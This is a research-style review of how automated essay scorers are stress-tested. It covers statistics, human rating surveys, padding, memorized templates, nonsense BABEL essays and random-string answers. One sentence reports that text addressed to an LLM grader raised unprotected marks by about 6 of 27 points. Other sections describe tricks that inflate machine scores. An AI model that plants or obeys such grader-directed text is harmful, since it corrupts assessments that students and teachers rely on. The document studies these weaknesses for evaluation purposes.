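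Caldwell and Vigotsky advise researchers to interpret effects in their original units whenever possible. This is good advice for essay scores because a point on the scale already means something to students and teachers. A standardized measure is mainly useful for combining studies that use different scales.

### Walsh and Ivan's sample and its precision

The spread of the scores also depends on which responses the tester selects. Walsh and Ivan took between 42 and 60 of their 545 responses from each of ten score bands, so very low and very high scores were about as common as middle ones. The counts differ between bands because the system gave no scores in certain bands on some of the 30 questions.

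This design tests the scorer evenly across its scale, but it also widens the spread of the scores, which brings d_av closer to zero. If the scores in an ordinary group of students had a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1.17, the same drop of 0.29 points would give a d_av of about −0.36 instead of −0.24. The mean shift can also differ if a trick works better at some score levels than at others and those levels are rarer among real students. To estimate the average effect in a real group, a tester would have to weight each score band by how common it is in that group.

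Walsh and Ivan give a 95 percent confidence interval for every d. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value. For duplication, the interval runs from −0.33 to −0.16, so the drop in scores is unlikely to be due to chance. When Walsh and Ivan added a sentence naming the skill being tested, d was −0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.07. Giving the interval is more informative than only reporting no significant effect, because it also shows that a large effect is unlikely.

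The sample size came from the precision they wanted, an interval less than 0.2 wide. Pingouin gives a formula for the standard error of a paired d:

SE = √(1/n + d²/(2n))

With n = 545 and d near 0, the standard error is 0.043 and the interval is about 0.17 wide, which matches the printed intervals. For larger effects, the second term widens the interval. At the highest rate of spelling errors, d was −1.28 and the interval was 0.23 wide. This is slightly over the target, but the extra width does not put an effect of that size in doubt.

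The intervals are approximate for two reasons. The formula suits d_z, and for small shifts it makes the interval around d_av too wide when the original and altered scores correlate above 0.5. It also assumes independent responses, but the 545 responses came from 318 students. If an alteration tends to shift the scores of the same student's responses by similar amounts, the interval is too narrow.

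Large samples can make trivial shifts look important. A paired t-test, the usual check for whether a mean shift could be due to chance, gives t = d_z × √n. In Ravindran and Choi's test set of 10,356 essays, scrambling the order of text blocks shifted scores by −0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That gives a t of about −30, far beyond any usual threshold for significance, even though the shift is only about 1 percent of the score range.

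### When a scorer changes its mind

Generative LLMs may give the same text different scores because they usually pick each word partly at random, whereas EASE and DeBERTa normally give it the same score every time. If a tester scores an essay with an LLM, alters it and scores it again, some of the shift may come from this randomness rather than the alteration.

The variation between runs can be large enough to hide the effect of an alteration in a count of rises and falls. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring (2026)* describes an experiment in which three LLMs each scored 996 short answers three times. GPT's runs agreed exactly only 36 percent of the time on average. They typically differed by only 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the reliability coefficient was 0.935 out of a possible 1 because the answers differed from each other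 far more than the runs did. But a tester who scored these answers twice with GPT, without altering them, would find that about 64 percent of the scores had changed. If half of those rose, N_pos would be about 32 percent, slightly more than in the example with song lyrics.

DeepSeek's model was steadier, with 72 percent exact agreement, so testers need to measure the variation for each scorer. The variation can also depend on what the LLM judges. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), LLMs repeatedly rated texts such as summaries, and two models were consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency.

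*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports that three models repeated their marks exactly in only 36 to 50 percent of cases. It notes that greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, avoids this variation, although small numerical differences between runs still need a separate check. Another remedy is to average several runs. *iRULER* (2026), which presents a tool that scores essays and helps writers revise them, uses the average of five GPT-4.1 runs on each essay, at a setting that reduces randomness.

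Averaging repeated scores matters more for N_pos and N_neg than for the mean shift. Suppose that repeated scores of the same essay have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A shift is the difference between two scores, so its random part has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25, or 0.35 points. Averaging five runs per version reduces this to 0.16. Even with one run per version, the mean shift over 545 essays has a random error of only about 0.015 points. Random movements in opposite directions cancel in that mean, but not in N_pos and N_neg, which are counts.

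Random variation can also create a false pattern across score levels. If a tester selects essays because an LLM gave them very high scores, some of those scores will have been high by chance, and the essays will tend to score lower the next time even if nobody alters them. Essays selected for very low scores will tend to score higher. Walsh and Ivan selected responses by the system's own scores and used those scores as the baseline. The two tendencies should largely cancel out in their overall averages, but they could mislead anyone who compared high-scoring with low-scoring responses. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring the unaltered essays a second time and using the new scores as the baseline. Comparing the two sets of scores also shows how many rises and falls to expect from chance alone.

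### How the shift grows with the alteration

A single test shows how a scorer reacts to one amount of damage. A dose-response curve, a term from medicine, shows the average score shift at several amounts. If a scorer responds to quality, the score should fall further as an essay gets worse. In Walsh and Ivan's curve for spelling errors, the average score barely moved until about 30 percent of the characters were subject to errors, then dropped steeply. A tester would therefore call the scorer robust after trying only 20 percent, but not after trying only 45 percent.

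Kabra and colleagues altered between 5 and 25 percent of each essay and averaged the results over their tests. From 5 to 25 percent, the mean fall in score grew by 34 percent and the mean rise by 47 percent. These must be relative increases rather than percentage points of the score range, because for tests that add content the mean rise was between about 6 and 30 percent of the range for four of the five scorers. So if a score fell by 10 percent of the range when 5 percent of the essay was altered, it would fall by 13.4 percent of the range when 25 percent was altered. Most of the change in scores came between 15 and 20 percent alteration, and the team found that going beyond 25 percent added little.

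The share of essays whose scores rose, N_pos, was much steadier. For LSTM-MoT, the memory network and the BERT-based scorer, it changed by only about 5 percent between the smallest and largest alterations. Larger alterations thus made the undeserved rises bigger but hardly more frequent. On average, EASE raised the scores of 82 percent of the altered essays, and LSTM-MoT raised those of 7 percent.

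The steady N_pos is doubtful evidence of overstability, although Kabra and colleagues interpret it that way. If a scorer correctly lowers the scores of nearly all altered essays even when only 5 percent of the text has changed, its N_pos has almost no room to improve. The slow growth of the mean fall is better evidence that scorers underreact, but this evidence is limited because the averages combine tests that lengthen essays with tests that shorten them. A program that rewarded length would raise scores in one group and lower them in the other, and the combined curve would hide both trends. A separate curve for each test would avoid this.

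### What a report should contain

For the ten essays with song lyrics, a useful summary would take only a few lines:

- **Scale and rounding:** 1 to 6, with scores rounded to whole points before comparison.
- **Direction:** three essays rose, two fell and five stayed the same.
- **Size:** the average rise was 1.0 points among the essays that rose, and the average fall was 1.5 points among those that fell.
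- **Overall shift:** 0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.89.
- **Limits of the scale:** one essay started at the lowest score and one at the highest.

With more essays, the tester should also report the shift at each score level and a confidence interval for the mean shift in points. A tester who reports Cohen's d should include the formula, the standard deviations of the original and altered scores, and the correlation between those scores, so that readers can convert between versions of d. If the scorer can give the same essay different scores, the tester should report the same summary for unaltered essays scored twice.

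Repeating the test takes more information. Ravindran and Choi used a public set of essays with its official division into training and test sets, named the exact version of DeBERTa, and printed the full paragraph they added in one test, so another team could rerun that test almost unchanged. Walsh and Ivan describe the models in their scorer only as GPT-5.X, which covers more than one model, so an outsider could not be sure of testing the same system. For a commercial LLM, a report should give the exact model name, the date, the instructions and the settings, because the company may change or withdraw the model. When the software picks sentences at random, the tester should also publish the altered essays, or the code with the starting value of its random number generator, so that readers can check whether the alterations made the essays worse.

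## Whether human readers agree that the altered essay is worse

A negative test counts an unchanged or higher score as an error on the assumption that the alteration made the essay worse. If human readers would give both versions the same score, a scorer that does the same has made no mistake.

Software that alters essays by rule will make some harmless changes along with the damaging ones. In an early version of the synonym test, Kumar and colleagues changed "a happy man" to "a cheerful man" and "a simple life" to "an elementary life". The first change does no harm, but "elementary" is the wrong word. Shuffling sentences also has mixed effects. Answers to ASAP question 4 average about four sentences, which can be arranged in 24 orders. One of these is the original, and if the student was listing separate reasons, some of the others will read almost as well.

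The tester also needs human readers to judge how far the score should fall. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 finding by Ramineni and Williamson that e-rater seems less severe on language errors than human raters. A scorer with this weakness could pass a test that checks only whether added errors lower every essay's score, even if it takes off too little.

### The survey of 200 people

Kabra and colleagues showed 200 people original and altered essays through a survey website. One group saw the original essay with its score and then scored the altered version, while the other group scored both. Anyone who thought the two scores should differ had to give reasons, using keywords the team had taken from scoring guides.

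The survey covered eight of the fifteen tests. The "neither" column below is what remains after subtracting the two reported shares from 100.

| Test | Lowered the score | Raised the score | Neither | Average drop, as % of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics added (AddSong) | 91.8% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 32.8% |
| Grammatical errors added (ModGrammar) | 91.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 39.5% |
| True but unrelated facts added (AddTruth) | 88.6% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 29.2% |
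| Related Wikipedia sentences added (AddWikiRelated) | 87.2% | 11.3% | 1.5% | 38.2% |
| Random sentences deleted (DelRand) | 87.2% | 11.3% | 1.5% | 38.2% |
| False statements added (AddLies) | 79.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 23.9% |
| Sentences repeated (RepeatSent) | 71.6% | 13.6% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Sentences shuffled (ShuffleSent) | 68.6% | 14.5% | 16.9% | 24.2% |

On every test, most people lowered the score, so the survey supports the assumption that these alterations make essays worse. The support is strong for song lyrics and bad grammar but much weaker for repetition and shuffling, where around three in ten people did not lower the score. Some people raised the score for repetition and gave clarity as their reason.

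How a scorer should treat the shuffled essays depends on how the readers' judgments were spread across them. If two-thirds of the readers marked down each essay, a scorer should probably lower every score. If all readers marked down the same two-thirds of the essays and none marked down the rest, a scorer would be right to leave the other third of the scores unchanged. The table has no breakdown by essay, so it fits either case.

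In the two tests that added unrelated statements to essays, readers took off 29.2 percent for true statements and only 23.9 percent for false ones, even though falsehood gave them an extra reason to mark an essay down. Their most common reasons for marking down the false statements were relevance and organization, so they seem to have objected mainly to the interruption. A scorer that penalizes both kinds of statement equally may well be ignoring factual accuracy, but on this evidence it is not departing from what these readers did.

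The reasons readers gave are only a rough guide to what they noticed. Many cited relevance when marking down shuffled essays, although every sentence was as relevant as before. This looks like a halo effect, which Huang and colleagues describe as a rater's overall impression carrying over into the scores for separate criteria. Teachers show it too, for example when spelling errors influence how they judge an essay's other qualities.

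### Problems with the reported figures

Kabra and colleagues state in their methods that all the annotators scored the altered essays lower than the originals. Their table shows that a majority did, but that every test had exceptions. For shuffled sentences, 14.5 percent of annotators gave the altered essay a higher score.

The rows for related Wikipedia sentences and random deletion contain the same three figures. This is most likely a copying error, because adding text and removing it are very different alterations and the reasons in the two rows differ. Another version of the paper has the same duplicate, so a reader can't tell which row is correct. An error in the Wikipedia row would matter more, because the expected direction of the score change was least certain for that test. Without the two doubtful rows, the average drop across the tests is 27.5 percent instead of about 30.

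The number of people in each row is also unknown. It cannot be 200, because percentages of 200 people always end in .0 or .5. Either some participants did not take part in every test, or the percentages are based on judgments rather than people. If 50 people judged the shuffled essays, for instance, the 68.6 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

The drops in human scores are percentages of the original score, whereas the team reports machine shifts as percentages of the score range. On a scale from 1 to 6, a fall from 4 to 3 is 25 percent of the original score and a fall from 2 to 1 is 50 percent, but both are 20 percent of the range. Subtracting the machine figures from the human ones therefore doesn't show how much a scorer underreacted. It is also unclear whether the average drop includes readers who raised the score or left it unchanged. If it doesn't, the drop for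 shuffling, averaged over all readers, would be below 17 percent.

In an earlier summary, Kumar and colleagues reported a larger gap between people and machines. On a scale normalized to run from 1 to 10, people took off three to four points on average, while the scorers took off at most two. But a drop of 30 percent of the original score could reach three points only for an essay that started with a 10, so the earlier figure is too high unless it comes from a different set of ratings.

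### How the survey's design could have shaped the answers

People who are shown a score tend to make later judgments closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The first group may therefore have taken too little off the original score. Having to justify any difference could have had the same effect, since leaving the score unchanged was less work.

Participants may also have felt pressure in the other direction, to mark the altered essay down, because both groups saw both versions and could see that one had been tampered with. Comparing the groups would at least show how much the displayed score mattered, but the table combines them.

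Some differences in score would have appeared even without any alteration. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) checked for this by including pairs of identical texts among those that paid online workers rated for similarity, from 1 to 5. Identical texts should always get a 5, but the workers gave identical news items an average of 4.96 and identical film reviews an average of only 4.13. The table from the essay survey has no row for unaltered pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the alteration and how much from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

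Another problem is that Kabra and colleagues chose the tests by looking at the machine scores. They wanted tests on which the scorers had most clearly lowered the scores, to show that even there the scorers took off less than people did. But one of their conditions was an average rise of more than 10 percent of the score range, which would pick out tests with large errors. Another condition requires N_neg to be larger than N, but elsewhere in the paper N is the total number of essays, which no subset can exceed, so they probably meant N_pos.

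If the aim determined which tests were surveyed, the survey favours alterations so obvious that even the scorers responded to them, and readers might agree less about the other seven tests. If the large score rises determined the choice, the survey exaggerates the gap between people and scorers. Either way, its figures cannot be applied to the seven missing tests, which include the synonym test, where alterations are especially likely to be harmless.

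Finally, the team reports the participants' age groups and education but does not describe them as trained raters. Scoring programmes train raters to apply a particular guide, and a member of the public may penalise song lyrics more or less harshly than the guide requires. Training need not be a great obstacle, since people with little or no experience have scored about as reliably as experienced raters after practising on 20 essays with immediate feedback, provided that they passed an accuracy check.

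### Checks by experienced raters

Singla and colleagues asked two raters with more than five years' experience in language testing to compare altered essays with the originals, using 50 samples from each kind of test. The raters judged whether the score should change and, if so, in which direction. The team asked these questions instead of requesting scores because it considered them easier to answer and the answers more objective.

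For every overstability test except word replacement, both raters always wanted a lower score for the altered essay. They often commented that they could no longer understand it. The team reports a kappa of 1.0, but kappa corrects for chance agreement and is undefined when both raters give the same answer every time, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Including a few unaltered pairs would have given the raters a reason to answer "no change" and made their agreement more informative.

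These raters all agreed that shuffled essays should score lower, whereas 31 percent of the people in the larger survey did not lower the score. The difference may come from the raters' experience, but it may also come from the task, since it is easier to agree that a score should fall than to take a point off, especially on a scale with only four or five possible scores. Some of the essays the experienced raters saw also had the words within their sentences shuffled, and few readers would say those deserved their original score.

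For word replacement, the raters recommended a lower score in only 78 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.85, so an unchanged machine score would not be an error for roughly a fifth of these essays. For essays with a few trigger words added, the raters wanted a small drop, which makes leaving the score unchanged a much smaller error than changing it drastically.

Huang and colleagues used trained raters to check whether each alteration had damaged the intended property. They took 26 high-scoring responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students. Each type of task had four scoring criteria, such as grammar or cohesion, and they had an LLM worsen each response on one criterion at a time, which produced 104 degraded responses. They told the LLM to preserve the meaning and the other criteria, and to keep the length within 10 percent of the original.

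Two trained BESTEP raters separately compared every degraded response with its original. They knew that one of four criteria had become worse and had to name it. Both were right all 104 times, whereas guessing would have been right about 26 times. The survey's essays have no comparable check, and a tester can only infer from the keywords whether, for example, an added sentence damaged relevance or coherence.

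But the raters knew in advance that something was wrong and gave no scores, so the result does not show how much a degraded response's score should drop. It also does not show that the alterations introduced only the intended flaw. One response with added spelling errors also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences, which a scorer might treat as a grammatical fault. In a response with damaged cohesion, the LLM also replaced "in regards to" with "about", which is arguably an improvement.

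### Scoring both versions without knowing which is which

None of these three checks measures how much an altered essay's score would drop in real scoring, where the rater sees a single essay and does not know it has been changed. The 2001 study of e-rater came closer by using blind readers, but it had no unaltered versions for comparison.

A better design would mix original and altered essays into a normal scoring session and ask operational raters to score them with the usual guide. No rater would see two versions of the same essay. The tester would then calculate a human score shift in the same way as the machine's:

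human shift = average human score of r′ − average human score of r

If human raters scored shuffled essays an average of 0.5 points lower than the originals and the automated scorer lowered its scores by only 0.1, the scorer's drop would be 0.4 points too small. This difference measures overstability better than the scorer's drop alone, and it doesn't require assuming how much shuffling harms an essay.

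Blind scores vary more than side-by-side comparisons because different people score the two versions. As with an LLM's repeated scores, most of this variation averages out over many essays. If a single rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, rating each version of 100 essays once gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.17 points for the mean shift. Rating each version twice would narrow this to about ±0.12 points.

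Human ratings quickly become expensive as the number of tests grows. Fourteen of Kabra and colleagues' tests start from an original essay, so each essay would have fifteen versions. Rating every version of 100 essays twice would take 3,000 ratings, and the tester would need at least 30 raters so that nobody scored more than one version of the same essay or the same version twice. Applying only a few of the alterations to each essay would make this manageable.

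The results may also change what an alteration can test. If it barely changes the raters' average score, it can no longer test for overstability, but it can still test for oversensitivity, because the machine's score should barely change either.

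## Adding unrelated content or replacing the essay with it

Human readers rarely disagree that text on another subject should lower an essay's score. In the survey of 200 people, more than nine in ten lowered the score of an essay with song lyrics in it. An automated scorer that does not lower such an essay's score is therefore very likely wrong.

### What each kind of inserted text tests

Kabra and colleagues took their additions from several sources because each could mislead a scorer in a different way. To add related sentences, their software extracted key phrases from the essay question, looked up matching Wikipedia articles and picked sentences from them at random. To add unrelated sentences, it used articles that did not match the question. Comparing the two tests is useful because the added sentences have the same style and differ only in their connection to the question. A scorer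 that checks relevance should take off more for the unrelated sentences.

The team drew on the lyrics of 58,000 songs and on eight speeches by public figures such as Barack Obama and Queen Elizabeth II. In one altered essay, a student describes waiting to hear whether the family will get a puppy, and the next sentences are about lawful immigrants and the rule of law. Lyrics and speeches are both off the subject, but speeches tend to have long sentences, formal vocabulary and correct grammar, all of which usually go with high scores. A scorer that penalized lyrics but not speeches would be responding to style rather than relevance.

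Adding sentences copied from the reading passage tests whether a scorer gives credit for matching words. EASE may well do so, since one of its features is the overlap between the essay and the question. The expected result is less certain than for lyrics, because four of the eight ASAP questions ask about a passage and a quotation from it can be good evidence. A randomly chosen sentence will therefore sometimes improve the answer. The survey did not cover this test, so there are no human judgments of how often that happens.

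### How the scorers responded

The scorers behaved very differently when the team added text. The sizes in this table are percentages of the score range.

| Scorer | Essays whose score rose | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | about 80% | 12% | 6.2% |
| SkipFlow | not stated | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Memory network | about 50% | about 30% | not stated |
| LSTM-MoT | 8.6% | 6.1% | 27% |

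The share for EASE comes from a separate experiment on where in the essay the text goes. In that experiment, the memory network raised 49.2 percent of the scores by an average of 23.5 percent of the score range and lowered the others by about as much.

On a scale from 1 to 6, a student who padded an essay scored by EASE would have gained 0.6 points about four times in five and lost 0.3 points otherwise. With the memory network, the student would have been about equally likely to gain or lose 1.2 points. With LSTM-MoT, the student would have lost about 1.4 points nine times out of ten. Assuming every score changed, the mean shift was about +8 percent of the score range for EASE, close to 0 for the memory network and −24 percent for LSTM-MoT.

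Kabra and colleagues call each of these scorers overstable at some point. They use the word for EASE and SkipFlow because their scores shifted little, and for the others because the share of scores that rose hardly changed as they altered more of the essay. But the term fits only SkipFlow reasonably well. EASE's scores usually moved slightly in the wrong direction, which is a more obvious failure. The memory network's scores changed a lot but in no consistent direction, and LSTM-MoT mostly behaved as the test required.

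According to the paper's abstract, unrelated content raises scores on average. It raised EASE's average scores but lowered LSTM-MoT's, so anyone choosing a scorer needs the separate results.

The team expected lyrics, speeches and unrelated Wikipedia sentences to lower scores more than related material, but they all had much the same effect. LSTM-MoT's large drops therefore do not show that it detected irrelevant text. It may have reacted to something that most of the additions share, such as an abrupt change of vocabulary. The position of the added text also made little difference to the size of the shifts.

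### True and false statements

For the factual tests, Kabra and colleagues took true statements from a list of well-known facts and false ones from a web page of 101 fake facts. They checked that the statements from the web page were false and left out any that seemed subjective. One altered answer about the mood of a memoir contains two sentences on the difference between aerobic and anaerobic exercise. The memory network gave the original a 2 out of 4 and the altered version a 3.

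All the scorers gave somewhat higher scores to essays with true additions than to essays with false ones, as the team had predicted, whereas the survey readers did the reverse. EASE and the memory network raised the scores of about half the essays with false statements, which the team counts as a failure to penalize them. However, EASE usually raised the scores of 80 percent of essays, so it seems to have reacted to the false statements more than to most other additions.

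EASE cannot check facts. Kabra and colleagues suggest that the difference between true and false statements comes from contextual word embeddings, which represent a word according to the words around it, but EASE does not use them. A simpler explanation is that the two lists differ in wording. Jokes and textbook facts probably differ in sentence length and vocabulary, and a scorer can respond to those differences without any knowledge of the world.

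A cleaner test would change only whether an added statement is true. The tester could add "The Pacific is the largest ocean" to one copy of an essay and "The Pacific is the smallest ocean" to another. Over many such pairs, differences in length and style would largely average out, and a consistent gap between the scores would be better evidence that accuracy affects them.

### Padding in newer scorers

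Later tests used shorter additions, and the scores hardly changed. The first three rows below are from Ravindran and Choi's tests of their DeBERTa scorer, and the last three are from Walsh and Ivan's tests of Acuity Insights' LLM-based system.

| Added text | Mean shift in points | Shift as % of score range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 | −1.8% |
| Ten words typical of low-scoring essays | −0.13 | −2.6% |
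| An ornate but empty paragraph | −0.05 | −1.0% |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | −0.02 | −0.5% |
| A restatement of the scenario | +0.01 | +0.3% |
| A formulaic promise to be respectful | +0.17 | +4.3% |

To find the high-scoring words, Ravindran and Choi split their training essays into those that people had scored 4 to 6 and those scored 1 to 3. They ranked every word by how much more likely it was to occur in the first group, then added ten words chosen at random from the top 100 to the end of each test essay. One sample included "dependence", "theatre" and "extracurriculars". The low-scoring words were mostly misspellings, such as "negitive".

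Replacing misspellings with sophisticated words made a difference of only 0.04 points, so the scorer does not seem to give much credit for individual words. Ravindran and Choi suggest that it detects a mismatch between the added words and the rest of the essay. The test cannot confirm this, because a list of ten words at the end of an essay is also ungrammatical. The words do not purely measure sophistication either. "Extracurriculars" probably ranks high because good essays on one particular question use it, and it would be on topic in an essay on that question. The test also added little text. Ten words lengthen a 400-word essay by only 2.5 percent, half the smallest amount that Kabra and colleagues tried.

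The ornate paragraph has 26 words in three sentences and begins "Conceptual dynamics often emerge through the oscillations of undefined frameworks." Ravindran and Choi count the result as robust because they were looking for inflated scores and found no inflation on average. But a paragraph of nonsense at the end of an essay should lower the score, and a drop of 0.05 points is too small for a student to notice. This is overstability only if human raters would take off more for the same paragraph, which nobody has measured. The result also comes from only one nonsense paragraph.

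The expected result is clearer in Walsh and Ivan's tests, because a student who restates the scenario shows none of the behaviours that their scorer looks for, so the score should stay the same. Adding the restatement made the average response 77 percent longer but barely changed the scores (Cohen's d = 0.01). Naming the skill had just as little effect.

Only the formulaic sentence helped, raising scores by an average of 0.17 points (d = 0.16). The standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones, perhaps because the sentence supplied a sign of respect that the weak responses lacked. The gain is small, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence and acknowledge that several together might raise scores more.

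Generative LLMs that grade by following written instructions are also vulnerable to text addressed to the grading model. When Karjus and colleagues added such text to 100 essays, marks from a grader without protection rose by an average of 6.43 out of 27 points.

### Memorized templates

Some students prepare whole essays of stock phrases. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how they do this on the Pearson Test of English. The test draws on too many questions for students to memorize an essay for each, so they memorize a template, a fixed text with gaps for words from the question. Test preparation companies and social media influencers publish templates that they claim will get a high score.

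One template that the team found online has more than 220 words and only four gaps. It opens with "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world" and later includes the phrase "numerous other benefits in various fields". By filling the gaps with "working from home" or "public transport", a student gets an essay with an introduction, two supporting points and a conclusion while writing almost none of it.

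A template is harder to recognize than a song lyric because its sentences are so general that they fit almost any topic. Raters often give the student the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognize it only after reading nearly identical sentences in several other essays. Many students also combine memorized passages with their own writing, and raters differ on how much of an essay must be copied for it to count as templated.

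Raters found it hard to agree on which responses were templated. When two raters labelled each of 4,000 responses as templated or not, they agreed on 77.25 percent. Both called most of the responses templated, so they would have agreed on about 59 percent by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.446. For another set of responses, raters chose between no, some and significant templating. Samant and colleagues recall better agreement at the extremes, but they no longer have the figures because the company deleted the data.

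Templates may also explain some differences between human and machine scores. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools there teach students to memorize long passages, which human raters might mark down as somewhat off topic while e-rater rewarded their good grammar and structure. Perelman offers another possible explanation, that e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the".

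The tests that used a single sentence or paragraph are weak evidence of how well a real template would do. Ravindran and Choi wrote their ornate paragraph without first trying it on the scorer, whereas people who publish templates keep those that work. After each update to Pearson's template detector, online advice also moved to new templates, and the detector found fewer and fewer of them. To measure this risk, a tester would have to collect current templates, fill in the gaps for each question and repeat the test regularly.

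### Nonsense essays and e-rater

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL) to find out whether an essay needs to mean anything to get a high score. Unlike a template, which has at least a little meaning, the text BABEL generates is nonsense. Kabra and colleagues later used the program in their own work. Perelman's group designed it largely around a published description of e-rater, which estimated the quality of vocabulary from the length and rarity of the words, so BABEL fills grammatical-looking sentences with long, rare words. The group met once a week and finished the program in four weeks.

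Perelman submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays to an ETS website where students could pay to take a practice version of the GRE writing test. Each pair answered two tasks, one asking for an argument and the other for an analysis of somebody else's argument. On the scale from 1 to 6, none of the 38 essays scored below 4, and 16 received a 6. One of those 16 begins "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Most of the 16 were close to the 1,000-word limit, so length probably helped.

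In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) expected e-rater to give essays produced by Babel high scores because the sentences look well formed, the paragraphs contain suitable transitions, and the vocabulary is unusually sophisticated. The 2014 version of e-rater had nine scoring features, including grammar errors, sentence variety and word length, but none directly measured whether the text made sense.

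Perelman adds that his essays contain grammatical errors, such as "a affirmation" and the invented word "enlightenmented". He cites studies in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, found only about 40 percent of article errors and 25 percent of preposition errors. The essays thus scored high both because e-rater rewarded the appearance of good writing and because it missed some of the errors it was supposed to count.

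A 2016 version of e-rater added features for coherence and grammaticality. According to Perelman's reading of ETS's data, it gave mostly 3s and 4s to BABEL essays on the two GRE tasks, but still gave 5s to about three-quarters of those on a third task and nearly all those on a task that asks students to compare two sources. ETS also developed a detector that flags BABEL essays, but it can be accurate even if the scoring features have not improved.

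Both Perelman and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that no student could use BABEL during a supervised exam. ETS treats BABEL as an extreme form of cheating that a scorer should catch, while Perelman treats it as a demonstration that the scorer does not measure writing. He expects students to exploit the same weakness by memorizing rare words and inflating their sentences. The high scores show that e-rater could not distinguish sense from nonsense in these essays, but they don't show how much an ordinary student would gain, because a student's essay with a few memorized words is very different from 1,000 words of BABEL.

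### BABEL essays on the ASAP questions

Kabra and colleagues generated BABEL essays from keywords for each of the eight ASAP questions. They report that almost all the models gave these essays at least 60 percent of the scoring range. Readers can check this claim by converting the paper's average scores to percentages of each question's range.

For example, LSTM-MoT's average score on question 1 was 7.1 on a scale of 2 to 12, which converts to (7.1 − 2) / 10, or 51 percent. The other scores convert as follows.

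| Essay question | LSTM-MoT | EASE | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 80% | 40% | 64% | 88% |
| 2 | 30% | 68% | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 3 | 57% | 67% | 37% | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 37% | 67% | 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 5 | 55% | 75% | 33% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | 30% | 30% | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| 7 | 46% | 64% | 40% | 61% | 87% |
| 8 | 57% | 72% | 37% | 67% | 88% |
| Average | 45% | 65% | 34% | 81% | 92% |

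The averages reach 60 percent on every question for the memory network and the BERT-based scorer, and on all but question 6 for EASE. They never reach it for LSTM-MoT or SkipFlow. That makes 23 of the 40 averages, so "almost all" is an exaggeration.

The results are still bad for all five scorers, since an essay without meaning deserves the lowest possible score and even SkipFlow gave a third of the range. The lower figures are hard to interpret further without knowing what ordinary essays received. If students averaged 50 percent on a question, a scorer that gave nonsense 45 percent would barely distinguish it from their work. Averages also hide variation. LSTM-MoT averaged 33.9 out of 60 on question 8 but gave 53 to the one BABEL essay that the team prints.

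The BERT-based scorer did worst, although its designers had prepared for reordered paragraphs and off-topic essays. Those precautions evidently did not protect it against BABEL essays, which differ from both because they use words related to the assigned question in meaningless sentences.

LSTM-MoT also looks less reliable here than in the addition tests. It lowered most scores when the team added text, but it gave pure nonsense nearly half the maximum score range. A scorer can respond to an interruption in a student's essay without being able to detect that a whole essay is meaningless.

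### Random strings in short answers

*Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested scorers on input that included random letters, whereas BABEL essays consist of English words. The scorers were programs that grade short answers for correct content, and the test used ten questions on subjects such as chemistry, biology and English from a companion dataset to ASAP. Because these programs score content rather than writing, the results do not apply directly to essays, but they show how a scorer can give credit to meaningless text.

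The team used 25 methods to produce 25,000 worthless answers. Some were strings of random characters or words. Others were lists of nouns from the question and from student answers, correct answers with the words in random order, or text that GPT-2, an early generative language model, generated from the first few words of a real answer. A scorer passed if it gave the answer zero points.

One scorer used hand-built features, mainly short sequences of characters and words, and rejected about 77 percent of the worthless answers on average. The other, a neural network, rejected only 53 percent but agreed better with human raters on real answers, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.67. A developer who chose between them by QWK alone would have picked the neural network, which accepted about twice as many worthless answers.

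Both scorers were easier to fool with words from the question and from student answers than with general English. Random letters also worked very well on some questions. On one chemistry question, the feature-based scorer accepted more than 90 percent of the random strings and scored one of them, "nswvtnvakgxpm", as fully correct. This happened because the scorer had learned to associate the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" with good answers, where they often appear in words such as "constant" and "investigation" and in the abbreviation for kilogram.

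Letter sequences help the scorer recognize misspelled answers. On a content test, a student who writes "bambboo" should get credit for knowing that pandas eat bamboo, and the misspelling shares the sequences "bam" and "amb" with the correct word. But the scorer can also give credit to strings that just happen to contain the right letters. When Ding and colleagues removed the letter sequences and single words from the feature-based scorer, it rejected nearly all the random characters, but such a scorer will also reject correct answers from students who spell badly.

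The average rejection rates depend on the mix of methods, and most of the 25 methods produce text that no student would submit. The noun lists and the shuffled answers are closer to what a student might try if they remembered some vocabulary but not the answer. Up to 60 percent of the shuffled answers earned at least partial credit.

### Good answers to the wrong question

Walsh and Ivan's off-topic test replaced responses with sensible ones that real students had written to another question. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the other question tested the same skill and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. These drops are 18 and 36 percent of the score range, with a Cohen's d of −0.62 and −1.33. Both are far larger than any effect of padding on this system, and the drop was larger when the skill differed, as Walsh and Ivan predicted.

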